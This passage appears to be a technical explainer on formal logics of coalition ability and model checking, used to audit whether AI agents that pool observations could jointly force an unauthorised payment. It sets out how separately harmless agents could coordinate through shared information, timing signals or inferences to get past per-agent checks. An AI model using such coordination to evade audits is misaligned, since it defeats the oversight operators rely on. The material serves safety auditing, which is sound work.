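# Checking whether AI agents that pool their observations can force a harmful outcome

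## The question and the ideas it needs

Logics of coalition ability are formal languages for stating what a group of agents can bring about by acting together. Logicians and computer scientists have worked on them since the late 1990s, mostly with hardware, communication protocols and voting procedures in mind. They can also be applied to the safety of AI agents. Suppose one agent can read a firm's customer records but not move money, and another can move money but not read the records. A reviewer who checks each agent separately may find nothing wrong, but the two may still be able to do damage once they share what they see. Given a precise enough model of the system, a computer can sometimes work out in advance which groups could do such damage.

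### The transfer example

A small invented system shows the problem. Two secret bits, x and y, protect an account. One agent, Reader X, sees x, and another, Reader Y, sees y. A third agent, the Payer, sees neither bit but submits a 0 or a 1 to the payment system. An unauthorised transfer goes through exactly when the submission equals x XOR y (exclusive or), which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same.

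There are two versions. In the one-try version, a wrong submission locks the account for good. In the retry version, a wrong submission changes nothing, and the Payer can submit again.

Learning only one of the two bits doesn't help the Payer. If it learns that x is 1, the right submission is still 1 for one value of y and 0 for the other. If it learns both bits, it can always submit the right answer. So in the one-try version, a reviewer could inspect every agent and every pair of agents and find no group that is sure of getting the money out, even though all three agents together are sure to succeed.

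To hand such a system to a computer, someone has to write it down as an arena. Dima, Enea and Guelev (2010), in *Model-Checking an Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Knowledge, Imperfect Information, Perfect Recall*, give a definition that suits the purpose. An arena lists

- the agents, here the two Readers and the Payer;
- the states the system can be in, and which of them it can start in;
- the actions each agent has;
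- the transitions, meaning which state or states can follow when every agent has picked an action;
- the basic facts that are true in each state, and which of these facts each agent can observe.

The one-try version has six states. Four are starting states, one for each combination of bits, written 00, 01, 10 and 11 with x first. The other two are "paid" and "locked", and nothing leads out of them. The retry version has no "locked" state, so it has five states. The Payer can submit 0 or submit 1, and the Readers can only wait. From state 10, submitting 1 leads to "paid", while submitting 0 leads to "locked" in the one-try version and back to 10 in the retry version. The fact "bad" is true only in "paid". All three agents can see whether the money has gone and whether the account is locked.

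Everything here is deterministic, but the definition also allows several next states for the same combination of actions. These represent the effects of the environment, such as network failures, customer behaviour, or anything else the modeller does not want to attribute to an agent. The Readers have no action for sending a message. A modeller could add one, or leave the arena unchanged and let the group's plans depend on everything its members see.

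A coalition is any set of agents considered as acting together, and the remaining agents are the outsiders. The word does not imply a plot. Three agents give eight coalitions, including the empty one and the one with all three agents.

Groups can often force outcomes that none of their members can force alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) gives the example of the 1958 Treaty of Rome, under which a proposal from the European Commission needed 12 votes in the Council. France, Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands 2 each, and Luxembourg 1. No country could pass a proposal alone, but the three large ones could together. Those countries combined their votes, which are actions, whereas the group in the transfer example combines information, and only the Payer has an action that matters.

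The last idea needed is a strategy, a plan that prescribes an action for every situation the coalition may face. In the retry version, the Payer has a strategy that works without any help. It submits 0 and then 1, one of which must be right. This takes a little memory, since the Payer has to remember that it has already tried 0. In the one-try version, the same strategy fails whenever the right digit is 1, because the account locks after the first attempt.

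### "Can force" and "might happen"

The formula to check is ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F bad, where A is a coalition and F means "eventually" (many papers write a diamond instead). It means that A can force the bad outcome to happen sooner or later, whatever the outsiders and the environment do. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, explain the double brackets through a game between two players. At every step, the first player chooses actions for all members of A, and then the second player, who may take those choices into account, chooses actions for all the outsiders. The system then moves to the next state and the game continues. The formula is true in a state if the first player has a strategy that leads from there to the bad outcome, whatever the second player does.

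A coalition of the two Readers has both bits, which is all the information they need. The formula ⟨⟨Reader X, Reader Y⟩⟩F bad is still false in both versions, because the Payer is outside the coalition and may submit the wrong digit every time. If the Payer joins the coalition and can act on what the Readers see, the formula becomes true in both versions.

The phrase "let it act on what the Readers see" is difficult to formalize. In the original logic, every player sees the whole state, including the secret bits. Under that assumption, ⟨⟨Payer⟩⟩F bad is true even in the one-try version, because each pair of bits has a submission that works. An auditor wants strategies that depend only on what the coalition can observe, and there is more than one way to define such strategies.

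"Bad might happen" is a much weaker and older statement. In computation tree logic (CTL), EF bad means that some possible run of the system reaches a bad state, and AF bad means that every run does. Van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2003) point out in *Cooperation, Knowledge, and Time* that, for systems of several agents, CTL can only express that something is possible or inevitable, not who has the power to bring it about.

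In the transfer example, EF bad is true in all four starting states because some submission always works. AF bad is false in all four because the Payer could get it wrong, and in the retry version could keep getting it wrong forever. CTL therefore shows that the bad outcome is possible but not inevitable in both versions, even though a single agent can empty the account in one version and it takes all three in the other. An operator would want to know this difference when deciding which permissions to withdraw.

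The older notions are extreme cases of the newer one. In the setting of Alur and colleagues, where a combination of actions has only one result, "might happen" is the same as ⟨⟨everybody⟩⟩F bad, and "is bound to happen" is the same as ⟨⟨nobody⟩⟩F bad. In their example, engineers checking a protocol for shared memory wanted to be sure that no processor could be permanently shut out of a memory cell. The CTL version of this requirement is true if all the processors could cooperate so that processor a gets its turn, which Alur and colleagues call "collaborative possibility". The engineers meant the version with double brackets, which is true only if a can get its turn whatever the other processors do, or "adversarial possibility".

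*A Logic of Inability* (Wang, 2026) argues that safety guarantees consist of inability, since a container is trustworthy only if the thing inside cannot get out. It also distinguishes a coalition's inability to force an outcome from the outsiders' ability to prevent it. A coalition is unable to force an outcome if every plan it has can fail against some response. That response may differ from plan to plan, so the outsiders may have no single plan that always prevents the outcome. In the one-try version, for example, the Payer alone can neither force the transfer nor guarantee that it fails, because it cannot see the bits and may submit the right digit by accident. If the bits are random, it will do so half the time.

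### What a group knows

When plans depend on observations, we need an account of what each agent knows. In the standard account, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic*, an agent knows a fact when the fact is true in every world that the agent considers possible given its information. In an arena, those worlds are the states that the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one. Two states are indistinguishable to an agent if they give it exactly the same observations. Two histories are indistinguishable if the agent's observations and its own actions match at every step.

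Each Reader starts out with two states it cannot tell apart, and the Payer with all four.

| Actual state | Submission that works | Reader X considers possible | Reader Y considers possible | Possible after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 00, 01 | 00, 10 | 00 |
| 01 | 1 | 00, 01 | 01, 11 | 01 |
| 10 | 1 | 10, 11 | 00, 10 | 10 |
| 11 | 0 | 10, 11 | 01, 11 | 11 |

Suppose the actual state is 10. Reader X knows that x is 1, and Reader Y knows that y is 0. This is individual knowledge. Neither knows that the winning digit is 1, because each cannot rule out one state in which it would be 0.

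Distributed knowledge is what follows from the combined knowledge of a group's members. It consists of whatever is true in every state that all the members consider possible. Reader X considers 10 and 11 possible, and Reader Y considers 00 and 10 possible, so 10 is the only state they both consider possible. The Readers therefore have distributed knowledge that the winning digit is 1, although neither of them knows it and neither has sent a message. *Introduction and Overview*, the opening chapter of the textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge*, describes distributed knowledge as what a "wise man" would know if he had complete knowledge of what each member knows.

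Common knowledge is the opposite extreme. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The same chapter borrows John McCarthy's description of it as what "any fool" knows. To compute it, we follow chains of possibilities. In state 10, Reader X considers 11 possible. In 11, Reader Y would consider 01 possible, and in 01, Reader X would consider 00 possible. The chain reaches all four states, so the Readers have common knowledge only of what is true in all four. This includes the rules of the system, if we assume that each Reader knows them and knows the other does, but nothing about the values of the bits.

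What everyone in the group knows lies between the two and is easily confused with common knowledge. In state 10, both Readers know that the state is not 01, because Reader X sees that x is 1 and Reader Y sees that y is 0. But Reader X considers 11 possible, and in 11 Reader Y could not rule out 01. So Reader X does not know that Reader Y knows the state is not 01, and this fact is not common knowledge.

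Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, arrange these notions in a hierarchy from strongest to weakest: common knowledge, what everyone knows, what someone knows, and distributed knowledge. They treat communication as a way to move a group's knowledge up the hierarchy. If all processors read everything they know from one common memory, the levels are equivalent, so any distributed knowledge is also common knowledge.

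The climb can happen in unexpected ways. Halpern and Moses retell the puzzle of the muddy children, in which a father tells a group of children something each of them already knew, and the children can then work out things they could not before. The same can happen with the Readers. Suppose the state is 10 and somebody announces to all three agents that it is not 01, which both Readers already knew. Somebody then asks the Readers whether they know the winning digit, and they answer truthfully and at the same time. If the state were 00, Reader X would see a 0, rule out 01, and answer yes. If it were 11, Reader Y would see a 1, rule out 01, and answer yes. Since both answer no, anyone listening, including the Payer, can conclude that the state is 10, even though neither Reader has reported its bit. The Payer can then submit a 1. Without the announcement, both Readers would have answered no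 in every state, and the Payer would have learned nothing.

The weakest level of group knowledge matters most for an audit, because it covers what the members could come to act on if they talked. Halpern and Moses show that some joint actions need much more. Agents that must act at the same moment need common knowledge, which they cannot attain if their messages may get lost. The transfer does not require common knowledge, because only one agent acts and it only has to learn one digit.

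The modeller ascribes "knowledge" in this sense to the agents from outside. *Introduction and Overview* states that the agents need not compute it, and that the standard model credits them with every logical consequence of what they know. This assumption is harmless for an XOR of two bits. But if the dangerous fact were the solution to a hard puzzle whose pieces were spread across the group, the group could "know" it in this sense and have no practical way to find it.

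### Asking a computer, and waiting for the answer

Model checking means deciding by algorithm whether a formula holds in a given model. The user supplies an arena and a formula such as ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F bad, and the program returns yes or no. Alur and colleagues trace the idea to two 1981 papers, one by Clarke and Emerson and one by Queille and Sifakis. By 2002, engineers were using such programs to find bugs in industrial designs. A model checker accounts for every run the model permits, rather than only those that occur during a test, but its answer doesn't cover anything the model leaves out.

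A person can check the one-try version on paper. A Payer that receives both bits can get four different reports and has two possible submissions for each, so it has 2⁴ = 16 strategies. Exactly one of them, submitting the XOR, succeeds in all four starting states. A Payer that hears only from Reader X has four strategies, and a Payer that hears from nobody has two. Each of these strategies succeeds in exactly two of the four states.

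Checking every strategy becomes impractical as the number of Readers grows. With n Readers, a bit for each, and a transfer that depends on the XOR of all the bits, there are 2ⁿ starting states and 2 to the power 2ⁿ strategies. Five Readers give more than four billion strategies, and ten give a number of strategies with 309 digits. A useful checker has to reach its answer without going through them all, and whether that is possible depends on the exact question.

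A question is *decidable* if some algorithm always stops with the correct answer, for every arena and every formula of the kind in question, even if it takes a very long time. If no such algorithm exists, the question is undecidable, and every program for it will run forever, stop without an answer, or give a wrong answer on some inputs, however fast the machine. Individual cases can still be easy. The transfer example is easy under any reading of ability because it is so small.

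*Polynomial* and *exponential* describe how an algorithm's running time grows with the size of its input. Polynomial time grows like a fixed power of the size, so doubling the input multiplies the running time by a constant, say 2 or 8. Exponential time can double with every element added. On a machine that performs a billion steps a second, an algorithm needing n³ steps finishes an input of size 100 in a thousandth of a second. An algorithm needing 2ⁿ steps takes about a second for size 30, 36 years for size 60, and some 40 trillion years for size 100. These are worst-case figures, and programs that are very slow in the worst case are sometimes fast on the inputs people actually have.

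When players see the full state, the procedure of Alur and colleagues takes time proportional to the size of the arena. But they add in a footnote that the number of states is typically exponential in the size of the description a designer writes. Thirty yes-or-no variables, for example, give over a billion states. When players see only part of the state, the same paper reports that the question is undecidable in general, though whether it is decidable depends on what the members of a coalition share and how much they remember.

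### Where the logics came from

Two lines of work arrived at nearly the same idea at about the same time, one of them starting from games and voting. In *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games*, Pauly (2002) addresses a fault in earlier logics of action, which described what each agent could do as if it were alone. They left unclear what happens when agent 1 can bring about one state, agent 2 can bring about another, and both act at once. Pauly attached a small game to every state, so that only the combined actions of all agents determine the next state. In the resulting coalition logic, [C]φ means that coalition C can make φ true in the next state. Pauly had presented a version at a conference in 1999, and the doctoral thesis *Logic for Social Software* (2001) added an operator for "at some time in the future" and applied the logic to voting procedures, including the German parliament's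 decision between Bonn and Berlin.

The other line of work came from engineering. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman wanted to verify components that have to work in environments they do not control, and first presented alternating-time temporal logic, or ATL, in 1997. They also introduced the double-bracket notation. *Model Theory and Proof Theory of Coalgebraic Predicate Logic* (2017) describes coalition logic as essentially the part of ATL that concerns a single step.

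Neither logic could express knowledge. In 2003, van der Hoek and Wooldridge added operators for what an agent knows, what everyone in a group knows and what is common knowledge. The combined logic, ATEL, can express that if agent a knows a fact, then a has a strategy for getting agent b to know it too. Model checking remained polynomial. ATEL is still not enough for the transfer example, because it has no operator for distributed knowledge and lets strategies depend on the full state, including secret bits. Dima and colleagues later built a logic in which a coalition's strategy depends on exactly what its members have jointly observed.

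Work on language-model agents has so far relied mostly on the older methods. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) finds that temporal logic is the dominant way to specify what such agents must do, and that model checking is the most common algorithm for verifying it. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports that ATL*, a more expressive relative of ATL, remains the dominant specification language in tools for multi-agent systems generally. The paper, which studies negotiation between language-model agents, found no earlier work that applied such verification to their negotiation protocols. It checks individual messages at runtime instead, because full model checking would have been too computationally demanding for a live system.

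## What it can mean that a group is able to force an outcome

The Payer can empty the one-try account by itself under the original definition of "can", but not under most later ones. In *Reasoning about Strategic Abilities*, Bulling, Jamroga and Popovici review about 70 years of work on ability in philosophy, logic and artificial intelligence, and conclude that ability has no single formal characterization. An auditor has to pick a definition, and the choice affects which groups the audit flags.

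### What a strategy may depend on

A definition of ability must specify what information a strategy may use and how much the agent remembers. With perfect information, a strategy may prescribe different actions in any two states, even if the agent cannot tell them apart. With imperfect information, it must be uniform, meaning that it prescribes the same action wherever the agent's observations are the same. A memoryless strategy depends only on the current moment, while a strategy with perfect recall may depend on the whole history. Researchers label the four combinations using I or i for perfect or imperfect information, followed by R or r for perfect recall or no memory.

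| Label | What an agent's action may depend on |
|---|---|
| Ir | the current state, including the parts the agent cannot see |
| IR | the whole history of states, including the parts the agent cannot see |
| ir | the agent's current observation |
| iR | the whole history of the agent's observations |

Bulling and colleagues illustrate the differences with a shell game. A shuffler puts a ball in one of two open shells, in full view of a guesser, and then turns the shells over so that the two possible positions look the same. The guesser wins by picking the shell with the ball. A guesser with perfect information can guarantee a win, because its strategy may depend on where the ball is. A guesser with imperfect information but perfect recall can too, because it saw where the ball went. A memoryless guesser with imperfect information has to pick the same shell in both positions, so it cannot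 be sure of winning.

Memory makes no such difference to a coalition that sees the whole state. If it can force the bad outcome from some state of a finite arena, there is a smallest number of steps within which it can do so, and the current state is enough to determine a move that reduces this number. So for a goal of the form F bad, Ir and IR give the same verdicts, and memory matters only when part of the state is hidden.

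### Knowing that a winning strategy exists

ATEL, the logic that added knowledge operators to ATL, lets strategies depend on the full state. Replacing ⟨⟨Payer⟩⟩F bad with K⟨⟨Payer⟩⟩F bad, where K means "the Payer knows that", does not correct for this, as Jamroga (2003) showed with a card game in *Some Remarks on Alternating Temporal Epistemic Logic*.

The deck has an ace, a king and a queen. The ace beats the king, the king beats the queen, and the queen beats the ace. Two players get one card each, and player 1 may then keep its card or trade it for the one left in the deck. If player 1 holds the ace and the opponent has the king, player 1 wins by keeping the ace. If the opponent has the queen instead, player 1 wins by trading the ace for the king. Every other deal also has exactly one winning choice. Each deal that player 1 considers possible therefore has a winning strategy. In ATEL,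 this makes it true that player 1 knows it can force a win, even though it can't tell which choice wins until after it has chosen.

The Payer is in the same position. It considers all four combinations of bits possible, and each has a submission that works, so K⟨⟨Payer⟩⟩F bad is true in ATEL even in the one-try version. But the Payer cannot tell which submission will work.

The problem is the order of "for every" and "there is". The ATEL formula means that for every state the Payer considers possible, there is a strategy that works from that state, but the strategy may differ between states. An auditor wants to know whether there is a single strategy that works from all of those states. Logicians call the weaker condition ability *de dicto* and the stronger one ability *de re*. According to the slides of *2018 KR Tutorial 1* (2018), in 2004 Jamroga and van der Hoek distinguished knowing that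 one has a good strategy from knowing which strategy it is.

The remedy is to require a single strategy that succeeds from every state the agent considers possible and is uniform, meaning that the agent makes the same choice in all states it cannot tell apart. Jamroga took uniformity from game theory, where von Neumann and Morgenstern had already required it of players. Once strategies have to be uniform, player 1 can no longer force a win from the start of the card game. Dima and colleagues build both requirements into the meaning of the double brackets, so a coalition that could succeed only by luck does not count as able.

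*Strategies in Sabotage Games* (Gierasimczuk and Thoft, 2026) contains a recent example of the same flaw. A runner tries to reach a goal in a network while a demon deletes one connection per turn. The runner's first move is hidden, and afterwards the demon knows only that the runner is at one of two points, each with a direct connection to the goal. In ATEL, the demon counts as knowing that it can stop the runner, because deleting the right connection would do it. But the demon does not know which connection is the right one, so under the corrected definition it cannot force a win.

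### Which states the strategy has to work from

Requiring strategies to be uniform solves only part of the problem. *Constructive Knowledge* describes a robber in front of a safe whose code somebody has set to 23087. "Type 23087" is a uniform strategy, since it prescribes the same action whatever the code is, and it opens the safe. The robber knows that some uniform strategy will open the safe but, without knowing the code, cannot open it in any ordinary sense.

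The robber has *objective ability*, which requires only that a uniform strategy works from the actual state, but lacks *subjective ability*, which requires the strategy to work from every state the robber considers possible. According to *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2016), the two readings coincide when every member of the coalition is certain of the current state and the formula does not nest one ability inside another.

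Groups can be in the robber's position too. In an example from *2018 KR Tutorial 1*, Alice, Bob and Cathy each vote 0 or 1, and none of them can tell which of two states they are in. In the first state, a proposition p comes true if at most one of them votes 1. In the second, it comes true only if nobody votes 1. In the first state, Alice and Bob can force p by both voting 0, but they don't know this, because in the second state Cathy could prevent p by voting 1. All three together know how to force p, because it comes true in both states if they all vote 0.

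It is easy to adopt the objective reading by accident. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) defines both readings for uniform memoryless strategies and counts a formula as true of a system if it is true in each initial state. On the objective reading, ⟨⟨Payer⟩⟩F bad is true of the one-try version, because from each initial state one of "submit 0" and "submit 1" works. The strategy may differ between initial states, so "for every" and "there is" are again in the wrong order, even though every strategy is uniform. On the subjective reading, the formula is false in all four states.

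Jamroga had noticed a similar oddity in the card game. Before the deal, player 1 cannot force a win. Under the definition, player 1 can force one immediately after any deal, despite still not having seen the opponent's card. An auditor can avoid this by requiring a single strategy to succeed from all the initial states.

Bulling and colleagues consider subjective ability the closest to everyday usage and the right notion for self-sufficient agents and teams. They think objective ability captures something important about machines and computer programs. A program, after all, does not have to know why its strategy works. If a programmer who knows a safe's code sets a robot to type 23087, the robot will open the safe, but it relies on the programmer's knowledge. In an audit of several agents, it therefore makes more sense to count whoever supplied the code as a member of the coalition than to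 say that the robot could open the safe by itself.

### How a group can lose an ability by growing

For a group, "every state considered possible" is ambiguous, because the members may consider different states possible. Under the rule that He and colleagues adopt, the strategy must work from every state that at least one member considers possible. Bulling and colleagues use the same rule as their baseline.

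Suppose an account is either open or frozen. A Cashier can see which it is and can try to withdraw the money, which works if the account is open and does nothing if it is frozen. An Intern cannot see the account's state and can only wait. If the account is open, the Cashier considers only that state possible, and withdrawing works, so the Cashier alone can force the withdrawal. If the Intern joins the coalition, the pair needs a strategy that also works from the frozen state, because the Intern considers both states possible. No such strategy exists, so under this definition the pair cannot force the withdrawal, even though the Cashier could still withdraw the money.

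An auditor who used this definition might find that a large coalition cannot force the harmful outcome and wrongly conclude that no smaller group inside it can. Jiang, Zhang and Perrussel (2015), in *Knowledge Sharing in Coalitions*, object to such definitions for the same reason. They propose using distributed knowledge, so the strategy has to work only from the states that every member considers possible. For the Cashier and the Intern, this leaves only the open state, so the pair can force the withdrawal. Under this definition, a coalition can force anything that a smaller group inside it can force.

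Jiang and colleagues' example is less convincing than their proposal. In their shell game, one guesser sees the ball and picks the shell, while a second guesser sees nothing and does nothing. They argue that under most earlier definitions, the informed guesser can no longer force a win once the second guesser joins. But the informed guesser has a strategy that wins wherever the ball is, and the pair can use it even if the strategy has to work from both positions. The pair would lose the ability to force a win only if there were a state from which no strategy worked, as with the frozen account.

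Bulling and colleagues discuss a variant in which the group uses its distributed knowledge to choose a strategy, but each member then acts only on its own observations. Jiang and colleagues let the combined observations guide the later actions as well. Both versions work for the one-try account. If the bits are 1 and 0, the three agents can establish this at the start and settle on "submit 1". If the bits could change after that, the agents would have to keep sharing what they see.

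### Verdicts on the transfer example

The table below gives the verdicts for the one-try version under three definitions. In each column, a single strategy has to succeed from all four starting states. Individual ability means each member acts only on its own observations, and pooled ability means each member may act on all the members' observations.

| Coalition | Perfect information | Individual ability | Pooled ability |
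|---|---|---|---|
| Reader X | no | no | no |
| Reader Y | no | no | no |
| Payer | yes | no | no |
| Reader X, Reader Y | no | no | no |
| Reader X, Payer | yes | no | no |
| Reader Y, Payer | yes | no | no |
| Reader X, Reader Y, Payer | yes | no | yes |

With perfect information, all four coalitions that include the Payer can force the transfer, because the Payer's strategy is allowed to depend on bits it cannot see. An operator who relied on this column would treat the Payer as dangerous by itself. With individual ability, no coalition can force the transfer, so an operator who used only this column would find nothing wrong. The Payer has to submit the same digit from all four starting states, and neither digit is right in all of them. Only pooled ability identifies the group that becomes dangerous when its members share what they see.

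Memory makes no difference to these verdicts, because a wrong submission locks the account. It does matter in the retry version, where the Payer sees the same thing after a wrong submission as before it. Without memory, the Payer keeps submitting the same digit, which is wrong from two of the four starting states. With perfect recall, it can submit 0 and then 1.

This strategy is uniform, even though the Payer's current observation is the same both times. Bulling and colleagues treat two histories as indistinguishable only if they have the same length, so a Payer with recall can at least count its attempts, which is enough here. Jiang and colleagues also let an agent remember its own actions. They point out that two different actions can lead to the same state, and an agent that remembers only states could not then tell which one it had chosen.

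With recall, all four coalitions that include the Payer can force the transfer in the retry version, whether or not they pool their observations. Without memory, the results for individual and pooled ability are the same as in the table, so a memoryless check would miss an agent that can empty the account alone. Auditors could easily make this mistake, since He and colleagues describe uniform memoryless strategies as a standard choice and as directly relevant to existing model checkers such as MCMAS.

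The modeller can avoid the problem by adding the memory to the arena's states. Suppose each state also records whether an attempt has failed, and the Payer can see this. The retry version then has nine states instead of five: four before any failure, four after one, and "paid". A memoryless Payer can now submit 0 until an attempt fails, and 1 after that.

The standard definition with perfect recall has a further problem when one ability is nested inside another, as in "Reader X can bring about a situation in which the Payer can force the transfer". Bulling and colleagues show that agents lose their past observations when the evaluation reaches the inner ability. In the shell game, the guesser can force a win from the start. But the shuffler can place the ball and close the shells, after which the guesser counts as unable to win, as if it had never seen the ball. They propose a definition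 that keeps the history when the inner ability is evaluated, and prove that this change makes a difference on the subjective reading, but not on the objective reading or under perfect information.

### Whether members know one another's strategies

Members of a coalition may also need to know each other's plans. Suppose Reader X files a routine report every day, early if x is 1 and late otherwise, and the Payer can see when it arrives. The Payer can learn x from the timing only if it knows that Reader X is following this plan.

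The usual definitions of ability ignore this difference, because they only require that a suitable combination of strategies exists. One such combination is "file early when x is 1" with a Payer that interprets the timing this way. The opposite code would also work. Two agents that had not agreed on a code could not know which one to use, but the definitions treat them as if they had agreed. This assumption is cautious for an audit, because it can make a group look more capable than it is but will not cause the audit to miss a group that has found a way to coordinate.

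Some logics make explicit what agents are assumed to know about each other's strategies. *An Epistemic Strategy Logic* (Huang and van der Meyden, 2014) includes each agent's strategy in the state of the system, so it can express what agents would know if they knew the others' strategies. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies*, Sierra Miranda and Studer (2025) observe that most work assumes either that no agent knows any other agent's strategy or that all strategies are common knowledge. Belardinelli and colleagues had already allowed cases in between by listing, for each agent, the others whose strategies it knows. Sierra Miranda and Studer extend such lists to chains, such as "a knows that b knows c's strategy".

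The cooperative card game Hanabi illustrates why the chains matter. Players see everyone's cards except their own and build stacks upwards from 1. Suppose player a sees that b holds a 1 and c holds a 2. Player a could tell b about the 1, and b would play it, but it is better to tell c about the 2. If b works out that this hint makes sense only if b has a 1, then b plays the 1 and c plays the 2, so one hint places two cards.

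In the formal model, player a's strategy is to give c the hint if b has a 1, and otherwise to tell b that it has no 1s. If b knows this strategy, it can infer from the hint to c that it has a 1. Without knowing the strategy, b cannot rule out that a would have given c the hint even if b had no 1s. Player a can safely choose this hint only if a also knows that b knows the strategy.

Some tasks require common knowledge, the infinite chain in which everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Sierra Miranda and Studer consider two agents with the inputs 0 and 1. Both agents know the inputs, and they must agree on one of the two values and make the result common knowledge. One agent's strategy is to pick either the smaller or the larger value, and it does not announce which. The result is then common knowledge if and only if that agent's strategy is common knowledge.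 Model checking in Sierra Miranda and Studer's logic is decidable for formulas that do not mention common knowledge, but it is not known whether it is decidable for formulas that do.

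## Acting on pooled observations

In the one-try account, only pooled ability singles out the three agents who can get the money out together. Dima and colleagues give the exact definition.

### The definition

For a coalition A, a joint observation records which of the facts visible to at least one member are currently true. A strategy for A is a function σ that takes the sequence of joint observations so far and returns a joint action, with one action for each member. The Payer's next submission may therefore depend on anything either Reader has seen, now or earlier. Two histories are indistinguishable to A if they have the same length and agree at every step on the joint observation and on the actions of A's members.

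At a given moment, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F bad is true if a single strategy σ leads to the bad outcome on every run in which A follows σ and which A cannot tell apart from the actual run up to that moment. If the members of A have already acted, σ must also agree with what they did. Dima and colleagues do not state this requirement, but without it there might be no such runs, and the formula would then be true only because no run could contradict it.

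Suppose the one-try account starts in state 10. Together, the three agents observe that x is 1 and y is 0, so σ only has to work on runs from state 10, and it can have the Payer submit 1. Reader X and the Payer alone can't distinguish state 10 from state 11, so σ would have to work on runs from both, and no single submission does.

An auditor looking for one strategy that works from every starting state only needs to check that the formula is true in each of them. If two starting states look the same to the coalition, this definition already requires one strategy to work from both. If they look different, σ may treat them differently, so the auditor can combine the separate strategies into one.

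The coalition does not have to notice when it succeeds. Suppose nobody in the retry version could see whether the money had gone. The Payer would still count as forcing the transfer by submitting 0 and then 1, because one of the two attempts would go through, even though the Payer would not know which.

### A supervisor who only gives instructions

Dima and colleagues imagine a "virtual supervisor" for each coalition. The members report their observations to the supervisor, which tells each of them only what to do next. If the members swapped observations instead, each could use the others' information later, alone or in a different coalition. Dima and colleagues want an agent to know only what follows from its own experience.

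In practice, an instruction can also convey information. Suppose the same two bits protect a second account, and the supervisor tells the Payer to submit 1. A Payer that understood the scheme would infer that the bits differ, and could empty the second account without help. In the logic, the Payer infers nothing from the instruction. Its knowledge depends on all the runs in the arena in which it submits 1, including those in which the bits are equal, so it has to see the money transferred before it knows that the bits differ. This difference matters when an auditor asks what a smaller group could do afterwards, but it does not affect who can force the first transfer.

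Dima and colleagues illustrate the definition with Alice and Bob, a married couple who work for the same company. When they arrive at work, somebody outside the model gives each of them a short task or a long one, but never gives both the long one. After work, one of them has to fetch their child from the nursery and the other has to do the shopping. The supermarket closes early, so whoever has the long task cannot do the shopping.

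Suppose Alice and Bob agree on a plan before work and don't communicate after that. If Bob gets the long task, Alice has to shop. She doesn't know which task he got, so she has to shop whenever her own task is short. By the same argument, Bob has to shop whenever his is short. When both tasks are short, they both go to the supermarket and the child spends the night at the nursery. Any other plan leaves them without shopping on some days. If they can tell each other which tasks they got, whoever has the long task can fetch the child while the other shops. If both tasks are short, they can agree on who does which.

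Before work, pooling what they know would not help Alice and Bob, because neither has a task yet. Unlike the agents in the one-try account, they have to keep pooling their observations during the day. They also need memory to track how long they have worked.

The supervisor amounts to an extremely good communication channel:

- Reporting is free. It takes no time, energy or money, and nobody has to give up an action to do it.
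- Reports arrive instantly, so an action may depend on what another member sees at that same step.
- Reports are complete. Every member passes on everything it has seen, truthfully, however much that is.
- No outsider can block, delay or alter a report, or react to the fact that the members are in contact.

These assumptions are cautious for an audit, because a group that cannot force the outcome with a perfect channel cannot force it with a worse one, as long as the arena is accurate. If the audit finds that a group can force the outcome, the auditor still has to check whether the members have a channel good enough for the plan.

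### What the members could tell one another

Complete reporting is a stronger assumption than it may seem, because a group can have distributed knowledge that its members cannot express to each other.

*Group Knowledge Isn’t Always Distributed (Neither Is It Always Implicit)*, by van der Hoek, van Linder and Meyer, gives an example with two agents and six states. In the actual state, a fact q is true. Agent 1 cannot rule out one state where q is false, and agent 2 cannot rule out another. Each agent can rule out the state that the other cannot, so their combined information rules out every state where q is false. By the usual definition, q is distributed knowledge. But the two agents know exactly the same sentences, and these sentences do not imply q. Every sentence of the logic has the same truth value in the two states where q is false, so neither agent can describe to the other which of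 the two it has ruled out.

Some logicians therefore use a stricter definition, under which a group has distributed knowledge only of what follows from the sentences its members know. Galimullin and Kuijer (2025), in *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge*, compare twelve definitions that differ in what members can share, how much, in what order, and whether all of them or only one must learn the fact. Under the usual definition, it does not matter how the agents share their information. They might point at the states they consider impossible or merge their databases.

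The problem hardly affects the arenas of Dima and colleagues, where an agent's information consists of the named facts it has seen to be true and the actions it has taken. The agent can always report this history as a list. The problem would return if an agent could observe more than it could express, for example if it saw photographs but could answer only yes or no.

Facts about ignorance cause a different difficulty. Suppose x is 1. Reader X sees this, and the Payer knows that it does not know x. Together they have distributed knowledge that "x is 1 and the Payer does not know it". The Payer can never come to know this, because the sentence becomes false as soon as Reader X tells the Payer that x is 1. Ågotnes and Wáng (2016), in *Resolving Distributed Knowledge*, use a sentence of this form to show that distributed knowledge concerns the situation before the members talk, and is not, as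 commonly thought, whatever they would know afterwards. They suggest that it could be the knowledge of a third party with access to what every member knows, which fairly describes the virtual supervisor.

Ågotnes and Wáng add an operator for what is true after the members of a group have shared everything. Its rules imply that each member knows a plain fact about the world after sharing if and only if the group had distributed knowledge of it before. The winning digit is a plain fact, so the Payer would know it after a full exchange.

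### When messages are limited or cost something

A group sometimes has reasons not to share everything. *Strengthening Agents Strategic Ability with Communication* (Huang, Chen and Su, 2016) describes a game with two coin tosses, v and w. Player A learns how many came up heads, and player B learns only the result of w. A then chooses action a or b, and B chooses c or d.

| Coin v | Coin w | Heads, as A sees | Coin w, as B sees | Winning actions |
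|---|---|---|---|---|
| tails | tails | 0 | tails | a with c |
| tails | heads | 1 | heads | a with c, or b with d |
| heads | tails | 1 | tails | a with c, or b with d |
| heads | heads | 2 | heads | b with d |

Without communication, the players cannot be sure of winning. If both coins show tails, A has to play a and B has to play c. B must then play c whenever w shows tails. When only v shows heads, this forces A to play a, so A must play a whenever exactly one coin shows heads. B must then play c when only w shows heads, and so whenever w shows heads. But c loses when both coins show heads.

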